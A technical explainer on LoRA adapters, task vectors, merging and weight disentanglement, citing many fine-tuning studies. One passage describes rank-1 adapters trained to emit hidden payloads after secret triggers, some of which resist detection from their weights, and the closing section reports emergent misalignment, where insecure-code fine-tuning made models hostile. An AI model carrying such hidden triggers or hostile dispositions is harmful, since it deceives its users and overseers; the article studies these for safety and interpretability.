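# LoRA libraries and task vectors as composable modules, and how interpretable they are

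## What are adapters, LoRA libraries and task vectors?

Fine-tuning is the continued training of a neural network that has already learned from a large general dataset. For example, a language model that learned to predict web text might be trained further on medical questions, or on English requests paired with database queries. This slightly changes its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. The weight difference, written ΔW, is the new weights minus the old ones. Anyone who has the base model (the pretrained network before fine-tuning) can add ΔW to its weights to recover the fine-tuned model.

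A change in this form is a file that people can store, share, delete, or add to a model alongside other such changes. The two formats that matter most here are the LoRA adapter and the task vector. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face hub, a site for sharing models, hosts over a million public models, many of them made with LoRA and similar methods. A collection of adapters that all fit the same base model is called a library. How far each adapter in a library can be treated as a separate skill, such as French or tax law, depends on what fine-tuning does inside a network. This also matters for safety, because a downloaded adapter can carry a behaviour that nobody advertised.

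### Adapter layers and LoRA

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Most of the weights are in large matrices inside these parts. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, so every new task produces a new copy of the whole model. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, one copy takes 350 gigabytes, so a hundred tasks would take 35 terabytes.

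Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, introduced the bottleneck adapter for language models. They froze BERT, an early transformer from Google, and inserted two small trainable blocks into each layer. Each block projects its d input numbers down to a much smaller number, m, applies a nonlinear function, projects back up to d and adds the result to the input. Each block has 2md + d + m weights. The projections start near zero, so at first the block passes its input through almost unchanged. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the adapters averaged 80.0 against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, while training 3.6% as many weights per task.

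The extra blocks run one after another with the rest of the network, which slows it down. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, measured a delay of 20 to 30% on a mid-sized GPT-2 model handling one short request at a time. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, adds no layers. It leaves each chosen weight matrix W₀ frozen and learns a correction alongside it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

If W₀ takes in d_in numbers and outputs d_out, then A has r rows of length d_in and B has r columns of length d_out. The rank r is small, often between 1 and 64, and α is a constant that scales the correction. Dividing by r reduces the need to retune the training settings when r changes. A starts random and B starts at zero, so BA is initially zero and training begins from the unmodified base model.

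Full fine-tuning of a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size, adjusts 16,777,216 weights. A LoRA of rank 8 trains 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, which is 1/256 as many. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of attention matrix at rank 4, which shrank the file per task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Storing a hundred tasks then takes about 354 gigabytes, of which 350 are the shared base model.

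BA has the same shape as W₀, so an operator can add it to the weights before deployment without slowing the model down, then subtract it later to recover the base model. However, the merged copy serves only one adapter. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an alternative that current serving software supports, in which one server keeps a single base model and many unmerged adapters in memory and applies a different adapter to each request in a batch.

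Such severe compression often reduces performance only slightly. On WikiSQL, which tests turning questions into database queries, GPT-3 scored 73.4% with rank-1 adapters on its query and value matrices, 73.5% with rank 64, and 73.8% with full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues did not expect such low ranks to be enough for every task, and gave a language absent from pretraining as a likely exception. Thinking Machines later found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at rank 1, but learns less efficiently once the dataset exceeds the adapter's capacity. We can therefore learn a good deal about ordinary fine-tuning from studying LoRA modules, but less about training on very large datasets.

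*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) calls LoRA the "de facto standard" for parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The word "adapter" has widened to include LoRA. *Adapters* (2023), which presents a software package, uses the word for any method that trains few weights and keeps them modular.

### Task vectors

A task vector needs no special training method. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned a model in the ordinary way, subtracted the pretrained weights and treated the entire difference as one very long vector:

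τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

Here θ_pre lists all the weights before fine-tuning and θ_ft lists them after. To apply the vector, the experimenter computes θ + λτ and tunes the scaling factor λ on held-out data. With λ = 1 and the original base model, the result is the fine-tuned model. Other values strengthen, weaken or reverse the change. Experimenters can also add several vectors to try to adapt one model to several tasks at once.

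Any LoRA can be converted into a task vector by computing (α/r)BA for each adapted matrix and putting zeros everywhere else. Converting a task vector into a LoRA usually loses information, because full fine-tuning does not constrain ΔW to be low rank. A task vector has one entry for each of the model's weights and no obvious parts to inspect, while a LoRA is already split into a few directions per matrix.

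### What an adapter reads and what it writes

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or a piece of one) and updates it at every layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream and describes it as a running sum. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its output back to the stream. The individual coordinates have no special status, because the model would behave the same if the whole stream were rotated and every matrix that interacts with it were rotated to match. If the stream carries meanings, the place to look for them is therefore in directions, which are particular mixtures of coordinates.

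LoRA fits this description well. Leaving aside the scaling factor, and writing aᵢ for row i of A and bᵢ for column i of B, the adapter's output on an input x is

BAx = b₁(a₁·x) + b₂(a₂·x) + … + b_r(a_r·x)

Each product aᵢ·x is a number that measures how far the input points along row i of A, and it sets how much of column i of B the adapter adds to the output. Researchers therefore call a row of A a read direction and a column of B a write direction. A rank-1 adapter has one of each, so a single number describes all its activity at a given matrix and token. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) takes advantage of this with an adapter that modifies 448 matrices in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, so 448 numbers describe everything the adapter does at a given token.

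Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, point out that only adapters on the last matrix of the attention or feed-forward part write directly to the residual stream. An adapter on a query matrix changes which earlier words the layer attends to, and it affects the stream only through the frozen attention computation. Two adapters' outputs add exactly where they enter the stream, but their effects on the final text may not add up, because later layers are nonlinear.

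A rank-r adapter can change a single matrix's output in at most r dimensions, because every change is a mixture of the same r columns of B. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) suggests that the changes an adapter makes to activations may span substantially more than r dimensions. This is possible only across the network, where later layers transform the changes made by earlier adapters.

### One update, many pairs of factors

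The read and write directions in a LoRA file look like natural objects to inspect. Above rank 1 they are partly arbitrary. For any invertible r-by-r matrix R,

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

so the factors BR and R⁻¹A produce exactly the same ΔW as B and A, and the same model. A small case with r = 2 makes this concrete. Let R have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and compare two files for the same update:

| | File 1: B and A | File 2: BR and R⁻¹A |
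|---|---|---|
| First read direction | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| First write direction | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Second read direction | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Second write direction | (0, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 0) |
| Inner activity on input (1, 1, 0) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Output on that input | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 0) |

Both files give a ΔW with rows (3, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Someone studying file 1 would conclude that its first component responds to the first input coordinate. In file 2, the first component responds to a difference between the first two coordinates, so it outputs zero on the input (1, 1, 0). Because ΔW is the same, no test of the model's behaviour could settle which account is right. *Beyond Factor Aggregation* (2026) therefore defines a LoRA update as the whole class of equivalent pairs. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *New LoRA Skills Should Read but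 Never Write* that which pair ends up in the file depends on accidents such as the random seed and the order of the training data.

The standard remedy is the singular value decomposition, or SVD. It writes any matrix as a sum of one-direction parts, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, in which each part reads along a direction v, writes along a direction u and has a strength σ. The read directions are all at right angles to one another, so are the write directions, and the parts run from strongest to weakest. The decomposition depends on ΔW alone, so every equivalent pair of factors leads to the same one. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, compute it without ever building the full-sized ΔW:

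1. Apply a QR decomposition to B and to the transpose of A. This splits each into a matrix with perpendicular columns of length one and a small triangular matrix: B = Q_B T_B and Aᵀ = Q_A T_A.
2. Multiply the two small matrices to get M = T_B T_Aᵀ, which is only r by r.
3. Take the SVD of M, which gives M = ÛΣV̂ᵀ.
4. Map the directions back to full size with U = Q_B Û and V = Q_A V̂.

Both files in the table then give strengths of 3 and 1. The first part reads and writes along the first coordinate, and the second part along the second. For a 4096-by-4096 matrix at rank 8, this takes roughly half a million operations, while multiplying out BA alone takes more than a hundred million. The parts are unique except that one can flip the signs of u and v together, or rotate parts of exactly equal strength into one another.

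Rank-1 adapters mostly avoid the problem, since the only way to change their factors without changing the update is to multiply b by some number and divide a by it. That is one reason interpretability researchers like them. Masiak and colleagues instead put a nonlinear step between A and B, so the components can only be reordered or rescaled by positive numbers without changing the adapter's output.

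The form SVD produces is unique but not necessarily meaningful. SVD always makes the directions perpendicular, but nothing in training requires the concepts an adapter uses to be perpendicular. The weaker directions may have no meaning at all. When Hu and colleagues compared a rank-8 and a rank-64 adapter for the same GPT-3 layer, only the strongest direction overlapped clearly. They thought the others might be mostly noise that had built up during training.

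### Merging and routing

There are two basic ways to use several modules from a library at once. Merging combines them into one fixed set of weights, W₀ + λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂ + …, with the same coefficients λ for every input. The result is an ordinary model that runs at normal speed. Routing keeps the modules separate and lets the coefficients depend on the input, so that the model mainly uses one module for a database question and another for a French sentence. The coefficients can also vary by token or layer, and in the extreme case the router selects a single module. Some comparisons also include ensembling, which does a full run of the model with each module separately and averages the predictions.

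Merging can work because the modules share a base model, and fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way from it. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives a bound that shows why distance matters. If a loss function's slope changes at a rate of at most L, then the loss of the averaged model exceeds the average of the two parents' losses by no more than (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the parents' weights. However, the second parent may do badly on the first parent's task, which raises the average loss and makes the bound a weak guarantee for that task.

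Lotfi and colleagues compared the options on a public library of 256 LoRAs for Phi-2, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with each LoRA trained on a different language task. They mostly used ten adapters, which represented clusters of similar tasks. Routing with learned coefficients gave the lowest average loss of any method without access to the task's identity, and ensembling beat merging. The team averaged the A matrices and the B matrices separately, which may have hurt merging. This differs from averaging the updates because the product of the two averages contains cross terms, such as B₁A₂, that belong to neither module. The result also depends on which factors each file stores, since different pairs of factors can produce the same update. For example, flipping the sign of both factors of an adapter leaves its update unchanged, but averaging the original with the flipped copy, factor by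 factor, gives zero.

### Three claims about modules

To call a stored change a "skill module" is to make at least three claims about it, and each needs its own evidence.

The first is that modules are separable, meaning that each holds one skill and adding it changes only the related behaviour. The file is trivially separable, because the base model is frozen and removing the adapter restores it. Houlsby and colleagues relied on this when they wrote that their model has "perfect memory of previous tasks", since each task used only its own adapter. It is harder to show that behaviour is separable. A module that affects its own kind of input and barely changes results on unrelated tests would support the claim. A mathematics adapter that also made the model ruder or less willing to refuse harmful requests would count against it.

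Modules are composable if they still work when combined. A stronger definition requires the combination to do something that none of the modules learned alone. Merged scores close to the modules' individual scores, across many combinations and without further training, would support a claim of composability. Scores that fall further as more modules are added would weaken it. If the original training data is needed to repair a merged model, the support is only partial, because anyone with that data could have trained one joint model instead.

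Readability is the claim that inspecting a module shows what it changed. In the convincing test, someone who does not know the training data describes the module from its weights or directions, and that description predicts behaviour better than a description of another module would. Model organisms are models deliberately given a known behaviour, so descriptions can be checked against it. Failure on them would be evidence against readability, at least for the inspection method used.

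An adapter can satisfy one of these claims without satisfying the others. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained 48 rank-1 adapters, each of which makes a model produce a hidden payload after a trigger. Sixteen of the triggers were three-digit codes. The adapters for these codes were separable by the test above. They fired on 95.3% of new prompts containing their own code and on 0.1% of prompts with other codes, though on 4.5% when the code was a near miss. The team then gave each adapter's read direction to a second model, which they had trained to write text that strongly activates a given direction. For adapters with a topical trigger such as "Norway" or "violin", 69% of the texts named the trigger. None of the texts for the numeric codes did, and a search through ordinary web text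 reached only 5%. Another method might recover the codes, but selective behaviour evidently does not guarantee a legible direction.

Modules can also hold their skills and still fail in combination. Li and colleagues trained separate adapters for six GLUE tasks on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Plain averaging of the six left an average score of 0.016, where 1 is perfect. With the same adapters frozen, a small trained link between them brought the score to 0.823, so the averaging had scrambled skills that were there to be used. (The link did need training data from all six tasks.)

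Modules can be combined without understanding their contents. Ilharco and colleagues added task vectors together without interpreting their coordinates. A module also doesn't need to hold only one skill, since one that teaches both French and politeness might combine well with one that teaches chemistry. Two adapters could each be fully interpretable yet write along the same direction with opposite signs, and someone inspecting them could see in advance that they would cancel.

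## What happens when task vectors are added or subtracted?

The idea that stored weight changes can act as modules comes in large part from three operations that Ilharco and colleagues tried on task vectors. Addition combines several skills in one model. Negation subtracts a vector to remove a skill. Analogy combines the vectors of three tasks to improve a fourth that has little or no labelled data. None of these operations needs further training.

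### Addition, negation and analogy

Most of the experiments used CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies an image by matching it to text descriptions. The team fine-tuned separate copies on eight image tasks: car models, textures, traffic signs, handwritten digits, house numbers, scenes and two sets of satellite photographs. They then added the task vectors together and scaled the sum by a single tuned coefficient, λ. A model made from two vectors kept 98.9% of the specialised models' accuracy on average. A model made from all eight kept 91.2%, compared with 99.4% for a model trained on all eight datasets at once.

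Values of λ between 0.3 and 0.5, which scale each task vector to half strength or less, often worked best. This tuning was essential in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026), which added eight ordinary task vectors to ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models. At full strength, the sum gave an average accuracy of 32.0%, compared with 48.4% for the untouched model. With a tuned λ, it gave 73.5%.

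Addition also worked on text. Ilharco and colleagues downloaded six versions of T5, a Google language model, that other people had fine-tuned for jobs such as summarising news and judging film reviews. Adding the task vectors from two of these models kept, on average, 96.7% of the specialised performance. The team also tried to improve their own T5 models on four GLUE tasks by adding one vector from among 427 public models. The best choices raised the average score only from 78.1 to 78.6.

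*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* tested negation by subtracting each image task's vector from CLIP, scaling it by the factor λ that lowered target accuracy most while keeping at least 95% of the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs used as a control. On ViT-L/14, the largest CLIP model tested, average accuracy on the target tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size left target accuracy at 60.9%, so the vector's direction matters. Training the model to do badly on the target tasks lowered target accuracy to 3.9%, but ImageNet accuracy fell to 16.3%.

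Results for individual tasks varied widely around these averages. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4% to 2.7%, while accuracy on scenes fell only from 68.3% to 50.8%. Scenes resemble ImageNet photographs, so the team suspected that the 95% rule was preventing a larger drop. However, removing the overlapping classes from the control test made little difference.

In the language experiment on negation, the team fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments, after which an automatic classifier flagged 57% of its outputs as toxic. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did worse on both measures, with 1.8% toxic outputs and a perplexity of 17.2. Subtraction had a much weaker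 effect on GPT-2 Small, where the toxic share fell from 3.7% to 2.5%.

Across the image tasks, subtracting a task vector removed less skill when fine-tuning had added less. If a model already shows a behaviour strongly, further training on it gives only a vague direction to subtract. This matters for safety because negation may be least useful against the most firmly established behaviours.

An analogy uses the difference between two vectors to adjust a third. Suppose there are star ratings for Amazon reviews but only raw text from Yelp. The team built a vector for judging Yelp reviews as follows:

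τ(Yelp ratings) = τ(Amazon ratings) + τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)

The two text vectors come from ordinary next-word training, which needs no labels. With T5-base, the analogy raised accuracy on Yelp to 93.0%, from 92.3% for a model trained on Amazon ratings. This is close to the 93.4% from training on Yelp ratings directly. For T5-large the gain was only 0.1 points. In a similar test with photographs and sketches, analogies raised CLIP's accuracy by 3.4 points on average, about as much as collecting a hundred labelled examples.

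The most striking analogy result calls for more caution. The team added the vector for queens to the difference between the vectors for men and women, which raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on pictures of kings from 0% to 100%. CLIP already recognised kings, so the team renamed the class "something" to simulate a new concept, which made the starting score zero by design. They compared the result only with the unmodified model. The queen vector alone might have led CLIP to label many kings as "something", so we can't tell how much the analogy added.

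### Why adding weights can work

A neural network is a complicated function of its weights, so there is no general reason why adding two weight changes should add their effects. For small changes, however, a linear approximation may hold:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·τ

f(x; θ₀) is the base model's output on input x, and the gradient ∇f is how fast that output changes with each weight. If the approximation is good, applying two task vectors changes the output by ∇f·τ₁ + ∇f·τ₂, the sum of their separate effects.

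This would explain why effects add up, but it isn't enough to keep modules from interfering with each other. A database vector would still contribute its own ∇f·τ on a French prompt, and that contribution has to be close to zero to preserve the French skill.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, named this property weight disentanglement. Let D₁, D₂ and so on be the sets of inputs belonging to each task, with no overlap between them. The model is disentangled for these tasks if, over some range of scaling factors,

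f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ₀ + λᵢτᵢ) when x belongs to Dᵢ

f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ₀) when x belongs to none of the sets.

Each vector affects only its own task's inputs. The function f does not have to be linear. It also does not have to be accurate, since a useless module can still be perfectly disentangled from another.

To measure departures from this ideal for two tasks, they defined the disentanglement error:

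ξ(λ₁, λ₂) = E over D₁ of dist[f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁), f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂)] + E over D₂ of dist[f(x; θ₀ + λ₂τ₂), f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂)]

E means an average, and for a classifier dist is 1 if the two predicted labels differ and 0 if they agree. If adding the second vector changes 3% of the answers on task 1, and adding the first changes 5% on task 2, the error is 0.08, out of a maximum of 2. The measure omits inputs that belong to neither task, although the definition covers them, and it doesn't count output changes too small to flip a label.

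For CLIP, the error was low near the base model and rose when both factors exceeded 1. This fits the finding that addition works best with λ well below 1.

### Two small examples

A toy model has three weights, all initially zero, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. A positive output means "yes" and a negative one means "no". The model is exactly linear in its weights, so its gradient with respect to them is the input. Task A requires an output of 2 on its inputs, and task B requires −3. In the left column the tasks use different input features, and in the right column they share the third feature.

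| | Separate features | Shared feature |
|---|---|---|
| Input for task A | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Input for task B | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
| τ_A after training | (2, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| τ_B after training | (0, −3, 0) | (0, −1.5, −1.5) |
| Output on A: τ_A alone, then both | 2, 2 | 2, 0.5 |
| Output on B: τ_B alone, then both | −3, −3 | −3, −2 |

Disentanglement holds for every choice of λ when the tasks use separate features, but fails when they share one, because τ_B then adds −1.5 to the output on task A's input. The effects still add exactly, since 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the error ξ(1, 1) is still zero because both answers keep their signs. If we double τ_B, the output on A becomes 2 − 3 = −1, so the answer flips and ξ(1, 2) is 1.

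Task vectors can also interfere when they are perpendicular. Suppose a model's output is w₁w₂x, again with both weights at zero. Adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) alone leaves the output at zero, but adding both changes it to x, so their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks were usually close to perpendicular, and speculated that this lets them be combined. The largest exceptions were between similar tasks, such as the two satellite datasets. But two random vectors with millions of entries are also almost perpendicular, so near-perpendicular task vectors are weak evidence of separate functions.

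### Testing the linear explanation

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether CLIP behaves linearly during fine-tuning. They applied ordinary task vectors to the linear approximation of the model instead of the model itself. If fine-tuning stayed in the linear range, this substitution should barely change performance.

After adding all eight task vectors, ViT-B/32 averaged 71.4% accuracy, while its linear approximation averaged 57.1%. The linear account therefore cannot fully explain why addition works, because the nonlinear part of the model also contributes.

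In the same experiment, the linear approximation kept 81.9% of its own single-task performance after addition, against 76.5% for the full model. Its tasks interfered less, but its single-task performance was lower to begin with. So the team tried fine-tuning the linear approximation directly, which lets training find the best vector for that simpler model. Average accuracy after addition rose to 76.5% on ViT-B/32 and from 85.1% to 88.5% on ViT-L/14. Negation also improved. Target accuracy on ViT-B/32 fell to 10.9% instead of 24.0%, with almost the same ImageNet score.

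The resulting model must run in its linearised form, which typically takes two to three times as much computation as the original. The benefit also shrinks as models grow, partly because larger models have lower disentanglement error without special training.

Linearisation shows more concretely where disentanglement might come from. A linearised model's task vector is a weighted sum of the gradients at its training examples, so its effect on a new input x depends on products such as ∇f(x)·∇f(x′), where x′ is a training example. If car photographs and satellite photographs have nearly perpendicular gradients, a satellite vector will hardly affect the classification of cars. In the team's test of a satellite task in CLIP, the components that the trained model used were indeed much stronger on satellite images than on car images.

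Pretraining seems to create this structure. When the team fine-tuned randomly initialised ViT-B/32 networks on the same tasks, using a separate model for each task gave an average accuracy of 48.5%. Adding the task vectors together gave only 5.5%, about the same as an untrained network. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) says it is still unknown how pretraining produces disentanglement.

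In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) object that disentanglement describes the desired outcome without explaining its cause. They propose that a pretrained model uses different internal features for different tasks, and prove that this would be enough to produce disentanglement if the linear approximation held. The left column of the table above is an example of such separate features. They accept that real tasks often share features. As evidence for their theory, they show that the columns of CLIP's weight matrices are nearly perpendicular to each other. Random columns with as many entries would be too, so this does little to confirm the theory.

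Disentanglement is also in tension with the original results. A perfectly disentangled model gives the same output as the base model on any input outside the training tasks. The vectors for queens, men and women would then have no effect on pictures of kings, and analogies would fail. Analogies need vectors that usefully affect related inputs. The definition also assumes that tasks have separate inputs, which suits traffic signs and satellite photographs better than language. For example, a politeness module and a chemistry module should both affect a polite answer about chemistry, which strict disentanglement rules out.

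### Training vectors to stay out of each other's way

When ordinary fine-tuning produces vectors that interfere, one remedy is to change the training. Methods such as TIES instead repair the vectors during merging. In the shared-feature example, training could avoid the interference by finding (2, 0, 0), which gives the same output as (1, 0, 1) for task A but has no effect on task B's inputs. Ordinary training finds (1, 0, 1) because nothing in task A's data penalises using the shared feature.

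Porrello and colleagues add such a penalty. Under the linear approximation, a new vector τ changes the output on another task's input x by ∇f(x)·τ. They penalise the average square of this change, which they can write as

penalty = τᵀGτ

where G is the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the other task's inputs. This form is useful because G can be computed once, by whoever holds the data, and then shared in place of the data. In the example, the penalty on τ_A is 1 for (1, 0, 1) and 0 for (2, 0, 0).

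The full G would have a row and a column for every weight in the model, which is far too large to store. The team instead uses a Kronecker-factored approximation, which represents each layer with two much smaller matrices. One summarises the layer's inputs, and the other summarises how the model's final output depends on the layer's output. Computing the approximation for all eight image tasks took about four minutes, with 128 examples per task. The team calls the whole method TAK.

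Their comparison covers images and language. Except in the last row, each score below is the average accuracy after adding all the vectors with a tuned λ. The six language tasks mostly involve judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Training method | Eight image tasks, ViT-B/32 | Eight image tasks, ViT-L/14 | Six language tasks, T5-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 73.5 | 84.5 | 75.7 |
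| Linearised fine-tuning | 78.8 | 88.0 | 76.9 |
| Sparse fine-tuning (TaLoS) | 79.7 | 88.3 | 76.3 |
| Linearised, with a penalty computed from the other tasks' data | 85.6 | 91.1 | 81.3 |
| Linearised, with the TAK penalty | 86.0 | 91.6 | 78.7 |
| A separate model for each task | 90.9 | 93.8 | 85.9 |

TaLoS, from *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025), updates only weights to which the model's output is consistently insensitive across tasks, which avoids the extra computation of linearisation. TAK does clearly better on images. It also makes the choice of λ almost irrelevant. At full strength, ordinary vectors reduced ViT-B/32 to 32.0%, while TAK vectors scored 85.8%. In negation, TAK reduced target accuracy on ViT-B/32 to 3.4%, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 62.4%.

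The gain is smaller on language tasks. TAK improves on ordinary fine-tuning by three points, but the merged model still scores about five points below the 83.6% that joint training achieves.

Liu and colleagues use a simpler penalty, OrthoReg, which needs no information about the other tasks. It pushes the columns of each weight difference ΔW to be perpendicular to one another and of length one. They argue that this also tends to make the vectors for different tasks perpendicular. On ViT-L/14, OrthoReg raised accuracy after addition from 84.1% to 88.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, and from 87.0% to 89.2% with LoRAs on the attention matrices. The LoRAs improved even though they can't fully satisfy the penalty, since a matrix of rank r has at most r non-zero columns that are mutually perpendicular.

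They also report that the merged ViT-L/14 model reached 100.08% of the performance of its single-task models, and treat this as near-total absence of interference. However, OrthoReg's penalty made the modules combine better partly by making each one weaker. The merged model's absolute accuracy was 88.2%, which implies that the single-task models trained with OrthoReg averaged about 88%, compared with about 94% without it by the same calculation. On ViT-B/32 the implied drop is larger, from about 91% to 78%. TAK shows a milder version of this trade-off. Its merged T5 model keeps 98.9% of single-task performance, which implies single-task models at around 80%, compared with 86% for ordinary ones.

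This suggests reading relative scores alongside absolute ones. Both methods improve absolute accuracy, and TAK comes within about two points of separate models on ViT-L/14. However, both require control over training, so neither can fix adapters already on a public hub. TAK also needs a summary of every task that a vector should not disturb. If someone later adds a task to the library, its vector can be trained to avoid disturbing the old tasks, but the old vectors were trained without a penalty for disturbing the new one.

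### When the tasks are related

Weight disentanglement is an ideal that a model either meets or doesn't, and it is defined for tasks with separate inputs. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves conditions under which adding or subtracting task vectors works when tasks may help or contradict each other. The proofs cover a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and don't assume that it is linear in its weights.

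Each of their tasks is a yes-or-no question that depends on one pattern, written as a vector μ of length one. An input contains some tokens equal to μ, some equal to −μ and some irrelevant ones. The answer is "yes" if more tokens equal μ than −μ. For two tasks, the dot product ρ = μ₁·μ₂ is zero if they are unrelated, positive if they are aligned and negative if they contradict each other. The merged model has weights θ₀ + τ₁ + λτ₂.

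Addition provably gives low error on both tasks when ρ ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 1 − ρ + β, where β is a small constant. This means adding roughly the full second vector for irrelevant tasks, but only a little of it for closely aligned ones. The error bound for task 1 includes a term |λ|β, so the guarantee becomes useless if λ is very large. For contradictory tasks, no value of λ works for both.

Negation shows the reverse pattern. When the tasks are irrelevant to each other, any λ ≤ 0 that is not too large in magnitude preserves task 1 and leaves the model bad at task 2. A range of negative values also works for contradictory tasks. For strongly aligned tasks, there may be no suitable value, because removing one skill damages the other.

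However, the base model in this proof starts from random weights and has no skill at task 2, so even λ = 0, which leaves out the second vector, counts as successful removal. The theorem is therefore more informative about keeping a model from gaining a skill than about removing one it learned in pretraining.

To test the pattern on a larger network, the team fine-tuned an image transformer to tell odd digits from even ones, with the digits coloured red or green. In task 1, 95% of odd digits were red and 95% of even digits were green. In task 2, the colours were random (irrelevant), mostly the same as in task 1 (aligned) or reversed (contradictory). The table gives accuracy on task 1, then task 2, at the best λ for each purpose.

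| Relation between tasks | Keep both tasks | Keep task 1, remove task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 91.8%, 88.4% (λ = 1.4) | 95.0%, 50.3% (λ = −0.6) |
| Aligned | 95.6%, 92.5% (λ = 0.2) | 95.2%, 90.5% (λ = 0) |
| Contradictory | 79.5%, 62.5% (λ = 0.6) | 94.2%, 5.0% (λ = −1) |

As the theory predicts, aligned skills are easy to combine but hard to remove separately, so merging two modules successfully is not evidence that they can be separated. The 5.0% in the last row also shows why low accuracy is a poor definition of forgetting. Guessing would give 50% on a two-way question, so the model is systematically choosing the wrong answer. A model that followed only task 1's colour rule would score about 5% on the reversed digits.

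Li and colleagues also prove a condition for new tasks. Suppose the existing tasks have perpendicular patterns, and the new task's pattern overlaps with pattern i by an amount γᵢ. Error on the new task is guaranteed to be low if Σλᵢγᵢ and Σλᵢγᵢ² are both at least 1 + c, and every |λᵢ|β is at most c, for some c between 0 and 1. With one relevant task, γ = 0.8 and c = 0.02, this requires λ of about 1.6. A partly relevant vector must therefore be added at more than full strength, which is possible only if its side effects are small. The guarantees still hold when a rank-1 approximation replaces each weight difference, provided each task has a single pattern. A task with more patterns would need a higher rank.

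### Evidence from language models

Most of the evidence for disentanglement comes from image classifiers. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also found a region of low error in the language model T5-base, using one pair of tasks (judging film reviews and answering science questions). Liu and colleagues tested only CLIP. The language column in the TAK comparison covers six similar tasks on one small model. Li and colleagues report that their findings also held when they removed knowledge from Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights.

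Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, ran a more direct test on language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They measured how far the joint effect of two vectors departs from the sum of their separate effects. The departures were real and stable across random seeds. The pattern also carried over to new pairs of tasks, and all eight of the team's advance predictions about its sign were correct.

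The size of the departure depended heavily on the prompt. For one merged model, it was 6.9 points on coding prompts and zero on mathematics prompts. When the team put the same coding prompts into the instruction template used to train the adapters, the departure shrank to 0.3 points. In a chat template not used in their training, it was 12.5 points, contrary to the team's prediction.

Whether two modules in a language model interact therefore depends on the wording around a request as well as its subject. Developers usually test an adapter in the format they trained it on, which in this case would have hidden nearly all of the interaction.

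## Does one module hold one skill?

Developers usually name an adapter after its training data, but fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the data doesn't cover. An experimenter can check a single module for this, before combining it with others, by comparing the model with and without it on unrelated tasks. Another test is to take a module that holds two known behaviours and try to remove one while keeping the other.

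### Narrow training with broad effects

A striking failure of separability is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning models on ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code. The examples never mentioned the flaws or stated a harmful aim, yet some of the models' answers to unrelated questions became hostile, ranging from misogyny to talk of destroying humanity.

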